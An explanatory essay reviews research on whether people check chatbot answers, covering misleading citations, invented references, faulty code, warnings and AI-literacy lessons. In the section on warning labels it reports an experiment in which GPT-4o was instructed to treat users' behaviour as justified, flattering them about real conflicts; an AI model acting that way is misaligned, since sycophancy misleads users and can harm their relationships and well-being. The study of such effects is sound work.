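In June 2025 the broadcaster Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute. Gemini based part of its answer on a satirical Radio France segment and presented the jokes as fact. The link it gave led to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, but the video contained none of the information in the answer. A reader who checked only that the link worked would have found a real page from a well-known newspaper and might have looked no further.

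### How often do search-based answers go wrong?

The Gemini example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news and rated 2,709 answers.

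They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant problems with sources in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity.

The journalists' 31% includes answers that gave no source as well as answers with a misleading link. They had asked the assistants to use material from their own news organisations where possible, which may have made good sourcing harder than for an ordinary question. Those organisations also had an interest in how AI companies use their news.

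The type of question mattered a great deal. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Yet the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters had added.

These figures are about a year and a half old, although the EBU was still using them in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants were already improving when the journalists tested them. In the BBC's share of the tests, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier round.

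Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is more recent and more favourable to chatbots. Fact-checkers at this British charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and rated the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive political subjects. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In both cases, an answer could link to a genuine official page and still be wrong for the person asking.

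References have been harder for AI systems to get right. In April 2025, economists asked GPT-4o with web search about economics topics and requested citations from published papers. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025), written by one of the economists for Economist Writing Every Day, reports that at least a third of the references were not real. GPT-4o also cited weaker sources, such as the financial website Investopedia. GPT-4o is well behind today's models, so the current rate of false references is probably lower.

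### Do links and explanations help people spot errors?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how links and explanations affect reliance, meaning how far people adopt a system's answer. They gave 308 American adults, recruited online, eight difficult questions each, with two possible answers per question. Participants had help from "Theta", which the researchers introduced as an AI prototype with internet access. Participants didn't know that the researchers had prepared Theta's replies in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, and had made half of the answers wrong. The researchers also asked them not to search the web themselves.

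Some replies contained only an answer. Others added an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), three links, or both. Each participant saw every combination twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The table shows how often participants chose the right answer.

| Theta's reply | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
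| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But 68% of participants who saw links without an explanation still agreed with Theta when it was wrong. Adding an explanation removed most of the links' benefit.

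One reason for these low scores is that the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so participants' own hunches were often wrong too. Another is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them.

When Theta was wrong and participants opened a link, they got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they ignored the links. People who open links may be more careful in general, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Most answers were still wrong after participants opened a link, although the researchers had found the linked pages to be real, relevant and mostly accurate. Users of an ordinary chatbot can't count on getting links of that quality.

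Links also made people more confident in wrong answers, raising their average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with wrong answers without links. Some participants wrote that sources made an answer seem more credible, so a link can reassure people who never open it, without helping them catch the mistake.

Participants also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, though they still agreed 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. The contradictions were unplanned and occurred only on certain questions, so other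 features of those questions may explain part of the gap.

Theta was wrong far more often than a good chatbot would be. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, those with links and explanations would have answered about 74% of the questions correctly, and those with links alone about 69%. Somebody who agreed with every answer would have got 90%. Doubting an answer only helps people who can find out whether it is right. Otherwise, they can lose more right answers than they gain.

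Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues had watched 16 people answer questions with the real ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question was about putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number on each following square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer at first but noticed the mistake after checking sources. Participants in this study opened sources in 64% of the tasks that provided them, compared with 26% in the online experiment. People probably check more when a researcher is watching.

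### How many people check?

Surveys show higher rates of checking than the online experiment did, but they rely on what people say they do. In the Reuters Institute's six-country *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people who saw AI-generated search answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources, while 28% said they rarely or never did. Many said they verified answers on subjects such as health and politics through traditional sources.

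Press Gazette reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news always or often click from them to original sources, according to the institute's 2026 survey on news. The Decoder's figure of 4%, from the same survey, is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, including people who never use a chatbot for news. The two figures are consistent, since about 10% of respondents use chatbots for news and 42% of 10% is about 4%. The 42% is the better guide to what users do, though it ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

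Of the chatbot users who click through, 44% do so to verify facts, so the share who regularly check facts this way is probably well below 42%. People who use a chatbot for news may also be more interested in sources than those who use it for other things. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

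People's reasons for using AI help to explain these figures. In a nine-country survey described in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason, and only 21% said that AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. Opening several pages to check an answer takes away much of that speed and ease. Most users also see little need to check, since 75% of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers.

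### What do academic researchers do?

Academic researchers have more reason to check than most people, and more practice. Visani Scozzi and colleagues recorded 16 of them working for half an hour each and then interviewed them. The team didn't tell them at first that the study was about checking, to avoid prompting them to do it.

Nine of the 16 said that they did not trust language models but used them because they were useful. Several copied references into Google Scholar to see whether they existed, or opened a paper to look for a particular claim. But six put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that this need may never arise, and that if it does, the researcher may already have built other ideas on a false claim.

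Checking one claim can also make people careless about the next. One researcher doubted a quotation and searched for it in the original paper. Its two halves came from separate sentences in the same paragraph, which the researcher considered good enough. The researcher then accepted the next two quotations without looking them up.

Knowing the subject helped researchers notice errors. Those new to a topic often didn't check at all, and one admitted to accepting information that sounded plausible. This seriously limits judging an answer by reading it, because people often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well.

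Even a real source can mislead if it only seems relevant, a problem Visani Scozzi and colleagues call the "illusion of relevance". A chatbot often begins by restating the question, which suggests that the rest of its reply will address it, and then lists papers whose titles contain the right words. One researcher found that a paper with a promising title had nothing to do with the question, but could only tell after they "really checked the paper".

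Users can also miss good sources when an AI tool describes them wrongly. One researcher wasn't interested in systematic reviews and discarded a paper because an AI research tool had mislabelled it as one. Checking that the paper existed would not have revealed this mistake.

The team didn't count how many errors the researchers missed, but published papers offer some evidence of what gets through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online collections, and conservatively estimates that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Searching for the titles would have exposed many of them. The estimate excludes invented references that authors found and removed before posting their papers, so it doesn't measure how well checking works for those who do it.

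### Does running the code settle it?

Programmers can test what a chatbot gives them by running it, which most other users cannot do. If the chatbot invents a function, the program usually stops with an error message, but no such message appears when somebody pastes an invented article into an essay.

In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 scientists at the University of Michigan and studied chat logs from ten of them. Eleven said they ran the code and looked at the results. This works well when they know what the results should be. For example, one scientist used ChatGPT to rearrange data and could easily see whether the new table had the right form.

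But code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. One scientist asked ChatGPT to add a feature to a program that controlled a camera. It added the feature but also removed the lines that turned the camera on, and the scientist discovered the next day that the camera had recorded nothing overnight. Another asked for a program to process signals the way a published paper described. ChatGPT's version smoothed the data over a window twice the correct length and failed to remove duplicate events. The scientist accepted this code and noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.

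The missing recordings made the camera fault obvious within a day. The smoothing error was more dangerous because the program still produced believable numbers, which could have ended up in a paper. The scientist could have caught it by running the program on a short, made-up signal and comparing the output with a result worked out by hand. Only two of the 14 described testing code systematically.

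Four of the scientists relied partly on ChatGPT's own explanations. One was convinced by a function ChatGPT suggested because "it gave a good paragraph about it". Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, which suggests that relying on them is risky.

Most of the scientists were confident that they could catch errors. O'Brien doubts this, citing an earlier study in which programmers failed to identify the incorrect parts of 39% of ChatGPT's answers. Three of the scientists compared ChatGPT to a Google search. O'Brien points out that someone who thinks ChatGPT consults a programming language's official documentation could reasonably stop reading the documentation themselves. The lookup theory would then lead people to skip a safeguard, but O'Brien leaves it to future research to test whether people with this belief check less.

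### When is checking worth the effort?

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A user can check a chatbot's claim that 9793 equals 7 × 1399 with one multiplication. Checking by hand a claim that 9791 is prime takes longer, because the user has to try dividing it by all 25 prime numbers below 100.

Looking up a title takes seconds and usually shows whether an article exists. Checking whether the article supports a claim takes longer, because somebody has to read at least part of it. To find out whether the chatbot missed better articles, users have to do the literature search themselves, which is the work they wanted to avoid. Similarly, a reader can quickly compare one sentence of a summary with the original document, but has to read the whole document to be sure the summary left out nothing important.

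Software that checks citations is also better at catching invented cases than misrepresented ones. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, GPT-5 checked legal citations by searching legal databases and the web. It caught every case that did not exist, but only 84% of the citations that misrepresented what a case said. Steven Schwartz's question to ChatGPT about the Varghese case would have been a much better safeguard if he had asked a system like this, because it would have looked for the case in outside records. The figures don't include false alarms, though, and a lawyer would have to investigate each of those.

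Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Suppose a student needs one minute to look up a reference and would lose an hour if a false one got into the essay. If 10% of the references are false, the student loses an average of six minutes for each unchecked reference, so looking it up saves time. If only 1% are false, the average loss is 36 seconds, which is less than the minute the check takes. A lawyer who could face a $5,000 penalty should check every reference in either case.

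People therefore have a sensible reason to check less as chatbots improve. But to judge how much checking they still need, they have to know how often the chatbot is wrong on the kind of question they are asking. They can't infer much about its accuracy on obscure references or last week's news from a good record on everyday questions.

Tiredness can also make checks worse. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate chatbot answers in three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluency and let well-written but wrong answers pass. The researchers changed both the tasks and the evaluation forms between rounds, so it is hard to say how much of this came from fatigue.

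Users can make answers easier to check. After losing a night of recordings, the scientist with the camera stopped giving ChatGPT all the code at once, since a small change is easier to inspect than a new version of a long program. Someone working from a document can ask for the exact sentence that supports a claim and search the document for it. If the sentence isn't there, the user has found a problem within seconds. Otherwise, the user still has to read the text around it, but knows where to look.

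## Does a more accurate picture of the system make people safer?

Many researchers expect people to rely on AI more sensibly once they understand it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), for example, recommends teaching users how AI systems work and where their limits lie, so that they can better judge when to rely on them. Rismani and colleagues cite supporting evidence from adaptive cruise control, where drivers who understood the system's logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who only knew how to operate it. The researchers expected the same with a writing assistant, but in their experiment the people who had learned how the assistant works left more errors in their letters.

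### The writing assistant

Whenever participants pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the letter. The researchers had a language model add one spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five suggestions. The video on how to use the assistant took about four minutes. The one on how it works took nine, and explained how a language model generates the suggestions and how the text already in the letter affects them. The 24 people who watched the longer video did better on questions about how the assistant works. Oddly, they did worse on a question about whether it relies on AI at all, perhaps because some missed a "not" in the question.

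This better understanding made no measurable difference to how people used the assistant. The two groups asked for suggestions, accepted them, edited them and gave instructions about equally often, and they wrote similar amounts of the letter themselves. But the group that understood the assistant better accepted more of its flawed suggestions per word, and Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker, suggested more corrections per word for that group's letters. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

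A pilot with eight people had the opposite result to the main experiment. In the pilot, 22% of the suggestions people accepted after the shorter video contained mistakes, compared with 11% after the longer one. Rismani and colleagues used this gap to work out how many participants the main experiment needed. Eight people are too few to draw much from, and 48 is still a small number. The researchers also compared the groups on more than a dozen measures, so one or two could easily differ by chance.

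Language is another possible explanation, since two thirds of the group with the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that being a native speaker affected which flawed suggestions people accepted, but that check did not cover mistakes people typed themselves.

The participants were also novices, and nine minutes of explanation may do less for them, or do something different, than years of experience.

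The type of error matters even more. Language models rarely misspell words, and the researchers' software picked at random which suggestions to misspell. Knowing how language models work couldn't have helped anyone predict which suggestions contained a mistake, and if anything would have led people to expect good spelling. The explanation apparently didn't make people more watchful in general, but the experiment didn't test whether an explanation helps people anticipate the errors that language models really make.

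A different message did make writers more cautious. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied on an AI less when told about values it may have. But using fewer suggestions doesn't necessarily mean catching more of the bad ones.

### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, by Allison Chen and colleagues, describes two larger experiments. The researchers made three videos, each under five minutes, with the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. The first presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, the second presented them as tools, and the third presented them as companions with intentions. Three groups each watched one video, and a fourth group watched none.

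In the first experiment, 470 people rated how much they thought language models possessed each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The machine video didn't change these beliefs, but people who watched it were more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted than people who saw no video.

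Nine months later, the researchers showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people, except for a group that again saw none. They then gave everyone Kim and colleagues' eight factual questions, with answers from the fictitious assistant Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half also contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

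The companion video again changed what people thought a language model was, but the videos didn't change how often people accepted Theta's answers. Participants in every group agreed with Theta between 74% and 77% of the time.

The machine video did make a difference when Theta contradicted itself. The table shows how often people agreed with each kind of answer.

| Theta's answer | After the machine video | All four groups |
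|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 87% | 85% |
| Self-contradictory | 57% | 62% |

Participants as a whole agreed with contradictory answers less than with consistent ones, by 23 percentage points. Among people who had watched the machine video, the gap was 30 points. The video reduced agreement with contradictory answers and slightly increased agreement with consistent ones, so overall agreement stayed the same.

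Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine may help people stay vigilant. This is plausible, but vigilance couldn't have improved anyone's score much in their study. Theta contradicted itself as often when it was right as when it was wrong, so a participant who rejected every contradictory answer would have rejected equal numbers of right and wrong ones. In everyday use a contradiction is a better warning sign, since at least one of the two statements must be false, but real chatbots don't contradict themselves in half their answers. Users more often encounter consistent falsehoods, and the machine video gave no protection against those.

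### Where understanding has helped

The idea that people should learn how an AI system works owes a lot to *Tell me more?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), an experiment that taught people how a music recommender chooses songs. Participants quickly formed an accurate picture of the system, and those whose understanding improved most were more likely to end up satisfied with how it worked for them.

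However, listeners know straight away whether they like a song, so people could adjust the recommender, hear what it played next and learn from the result. Someone who reads an invented date gets no such feedback. Satisfaction also differs from safety, since a person can be very satisfied with a false answer.

*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* has a similar difficulty. People played a word-guessing game with an AI, and those who won more often had better estimates of what the AI could do. Their understanding may have helped them win, but they may also have understood the AI better because they had seen it succeed.

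Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, came closer to measuring safety. They gave 45 people French recordings with English translations by Whisper, a speech recognition and translation program. Each passage came with a multiple-choice question, which a second program answered from the English text. Participants had to choose which sentences a professional should retranslate so that the second program would answer correctly.

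The scoring rewarded people for knowing which sentence was wrong. A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a share for every sentence that a participant sent to the professional. For a passage of four sentences, sending one left 9 points, and sending all four, as someone who simply distrusted the program would, left none. Participants lost 6 points if they missed the sentence with the crucial error.

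Over 16 passages, participants' scores rose and they wasted fewer requests. They relied most on visible signs, such as a translation that seemed incomplete. They had the most trouble with errors that depended on the topic, although the program was noticeably worse at sport than at science. People with basic French hardly improved, because they sent more sentences rather than learning which ones to pick.

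Some of the improvement may come from getting used to the scoring, and each language group had only 13 to 18 people. Still, participants seem to have learned something useful about the program's errors by working with it, provided they knew enough French to recognise them.

### Do warnings and lessons work?

Few chatbot users will do 16 practice exercises, so companies and lawmakers tend to prefer warnings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant used a version of GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified, to discuss a real conflict from their own life. Most participants saw a banner above the chat throughout.

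The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A second banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third added that this can harm relationships and well-being. People who saw either warning trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective. But they were about as convinced as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

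Even the changes in trust were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. The experiment also can't rule out a slight benefit from the warnings, since for some measures the margin of error includes effects just above the smallest the researchers considered meaningful. Ibrahim and colleagues wonder whether the familiar notice that a chatbot "may make mistakes" has the same weakness. They did not test that notice, and it may work better if people find it easier to doubt a factual claim, such as a date, than a compliment.

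Telling people to be suspicious of an AI's advice can make them perform worse. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports on an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that gradually got worse. Urging participants to distrust the advice didn't improve their performance and tended to lower it.

Explaining why AI advice can be wrong might work better than just urging distrust. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave Estonian students in their last year of school a text about ChatGPT. Nineteen students read about how the system predicts text, what mistakes it makes and how to use it well, while the other 17 read only a general introduction. All then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested solutions, half of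 which were wrong.

| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions that students accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Right suggestions that students rejected | 37% | 19% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the difference in the second is statistically significant. Each student received four right and four wrong suggestions. On average, those who read the full text accepted about 0.3 fewer wrong suggestions, but also about 0.7 fewer right ones. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong suggestion 69 times, but solved the puzzle in only 22 of those cases.

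The experiment had 36 students, so it could have missed a real benefit. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which a short text did make people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. In one of these, the text warned participants that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, which told them where to expect errors.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people play the part of a language model going through its training. They reported better AI literacy than a comparison group (55.2 against 51.4 points). But trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, and the materials for both discussed AI's limitations. If reading about those limitations caused the drop, learning how training works added little to it.

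The best result for teaching comes from a longer lesson with practice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, and practised predicting whether a request would get a good answer, checking the answer and revising the request. Two days later they solved science problems with a chatbot, as did classmates who had not attended. The researchers supplied a request for each problem, and half of these left out important information.

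Pupils from the workshop used 52% of the incomplete requests unchanged, while the others used 67%. When pupils used one, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop pupils' final answers were slightly better, averaging 11.4 points out of 20 compared with 10.3.

School timetables decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop combined explanation with practice, so it is impossible to tell which helped. The pupils learned to notice something missing from a request, which is easier than noticing a false statement in a complete and fluent answer.

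The pupils' self-reported knowledge and attitudes did not predict how they behaved or how well they did. This is a reason to be careful with studies like *Train Yourself as an LLM*, where the gain in literacy is also self-reported.

### Can people learn by looking for failures?

Security experts find a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail, and users could do the same with a chatbot. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to look for problematic, questionable or unfair chatbot responses. Participants held 551 conversations and flagged any problems they noticed, but they often didn't find the ones they had expected.

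Afterwards, participants considered the chatbot more trustworthy, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many users treated their trick questions as an audit that the chatbot had passed. They looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or help with crimes, and could miss subtler ones. They also took a professional tone, quick replies and citations as signs of reliability.

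Not finding a mistake in a chatbot's answers is weak evidence that it rarely makes them. If it gets one question in 20 wrong, somebody who asks ten questions has a 60% chance of seeing only right answers. The chance is higher if those questions are easier than the ones they will ask later.

A rise in trust can be justified, since a sceptical user may discover that a chatbot is better than they thought. But it is hard to see why people who found problems should trust it more, unless its other, helpful answers impressed them. Tolsdorf and colleagues measured opinions, so we don't know whether participants would have checked fewer answers afterwards. Learning was easier in the translation experiment, because each passage had a correct answer and a score.

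### Why does knowledge change so little?

Rismani and colleagues suspect that people who had seen how the writing assistant works became overconfident. These people found it somewhat easier to use and may have trusted it too much. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a related finding that people with more AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

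This explanation fits the writing experiment, but not the others. People who watched the machine or tool videos became more confident in using language models, but they didn't agree with Theta more often than other participants. The Estonian students who learned about ChatGPT rejected more of its suggestions, whereas overconfidence in the system would have led them to reject fewer.

People may also leave errors they know about because they don't want to spend time fixing them. Participants had 20 minutes for the cover letter, and most in both groups noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes. Accepting a slightly flawed sentence to finish on time can be reasonable. But both groups had the same limit, so time pressure alone doesn't explain why one left more errors than the other.

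The Estonian students had no time limit and still accepted about half of the wrong suggestions. Those who took longer over wrong suggestions accepted fewer of them, but those who took longer over right suggestions also rejected more of them. Taking longer was therefore associated with more doubt in general, but not clearly with better judgement.

Paying people to be accurate tests more directly whether they just aren't trying. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions the researchers used. People with access to the model got 9% of the questions right. With a financial reward for accuracy they got 16%, still well below the 27% that people got without AI. Lack of effort therefore seems to explain part of the drop in accuracy, but most of the drop remained when people were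 rewarded for being accurate.

Fluent answers probably account for some of the rest. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), which reports interviews about a chatbot that gives voting advice, found that most users already knew something about the limits of language models, but few questioned what the chatbot told them. One user had a negative attitude to AI but trusted the chatbot because it seemed competent. A person can know that fluent text may be false and still see nothing wrong with the paragraph in front of them. This would also explain why the machine video made a difference only with contradictory answers, where the fault was visible.

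The most important reason, though, may be that knowing how a language model works doesn't help people identify which answer is wrong. "It predicts the next word" is an equally good reason to doubt every answer. Someone who reasons this way can become more suspicious, but will then reject right answers along with wrong ones, as the Estonian students did. The participants whose improvement was clearest had something specific to look for, such as an incomplete translation or a request with a missing detail.

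### Is it better to teach where errors occur?

Teachers could help people know which answers to doubt by telling them where a model tends to fail, without explaining why. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) uses two measures to decide which failures are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that occur on a given type of question. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers to that type of question divided by the number of right ones.

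Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. Eighteen of the questions are about local history, and it gets 6 of those wrong and 12 right. Local history then has a coverage of 60% and an error ratio of 0.5. A user who checks only those 18 answers will find 6 of the 10 errors, whereas someone with a general warning has to check all 100 answers or guess which ones are wrong. The other 82 answers still contain 4 errors, so the user would be wrong to treat them as safe.

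Stringham and colleagues showed 20 people multiple-choice questions and asked which ones they would use an AI to answer. The researchers then taught the participants descriptions of the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and repeated the questions. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail.

The benefit varied a great deal between subjects, as these examples show.

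| Subject | Correct predictions before teaching | Correct predictions after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Where predictions got worse, participants seem to have applied a description to questions it didn't fit. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends, and no comparison group saw the questions twice without any teaching.

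An earlier team had taught people the same descriptions and found no improvement in how many questions they answered correctly with the AI's help. Stringham and colleagues offer two explanations. The software that wrote the descriptions may have been too vague about the model's weaknesses. People may also have recognised questions the AI would get wrong but used its answers anyway because they didn't know the right ones. Knowing where errors occur would help these people only if they could look up the right answers.

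Lists of weaknesses also go out of date. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types of question on which GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and these accounted for 38% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o, they found only one such type, which accounted for 11% of its errors. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder to sum up in a few rules.

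An explanation of why errors happen could stay useful longer than a list of known errors, if it helps people work out where errors are likely. Someone who knows that models tend to guess at facts that rarely appear in their training text can see the risk in asking for a little-known person's birthday, even if no list mentions birthdays. They wouldn't have learned this from a video that explained only that a model predicts words.

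The translation experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. Han and colleagues gave one group of 15 people highlights on the parts of each translation that were probably wrong. Another group of 15 saw the program's transcription of the French speech, which could hint at the cause of an error by showing that the program had transcribed a word incorrectly. People with highlights did better on the task, but they came to depend on them and learned less about the program's weaknesses than people with transcriptions, who learned the most.

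The transcriptions were in French, so they were of little use to anyone who couldn't read it. The software that produced the highlights could compare each translation with a correct English version, which ordinary users would not have.
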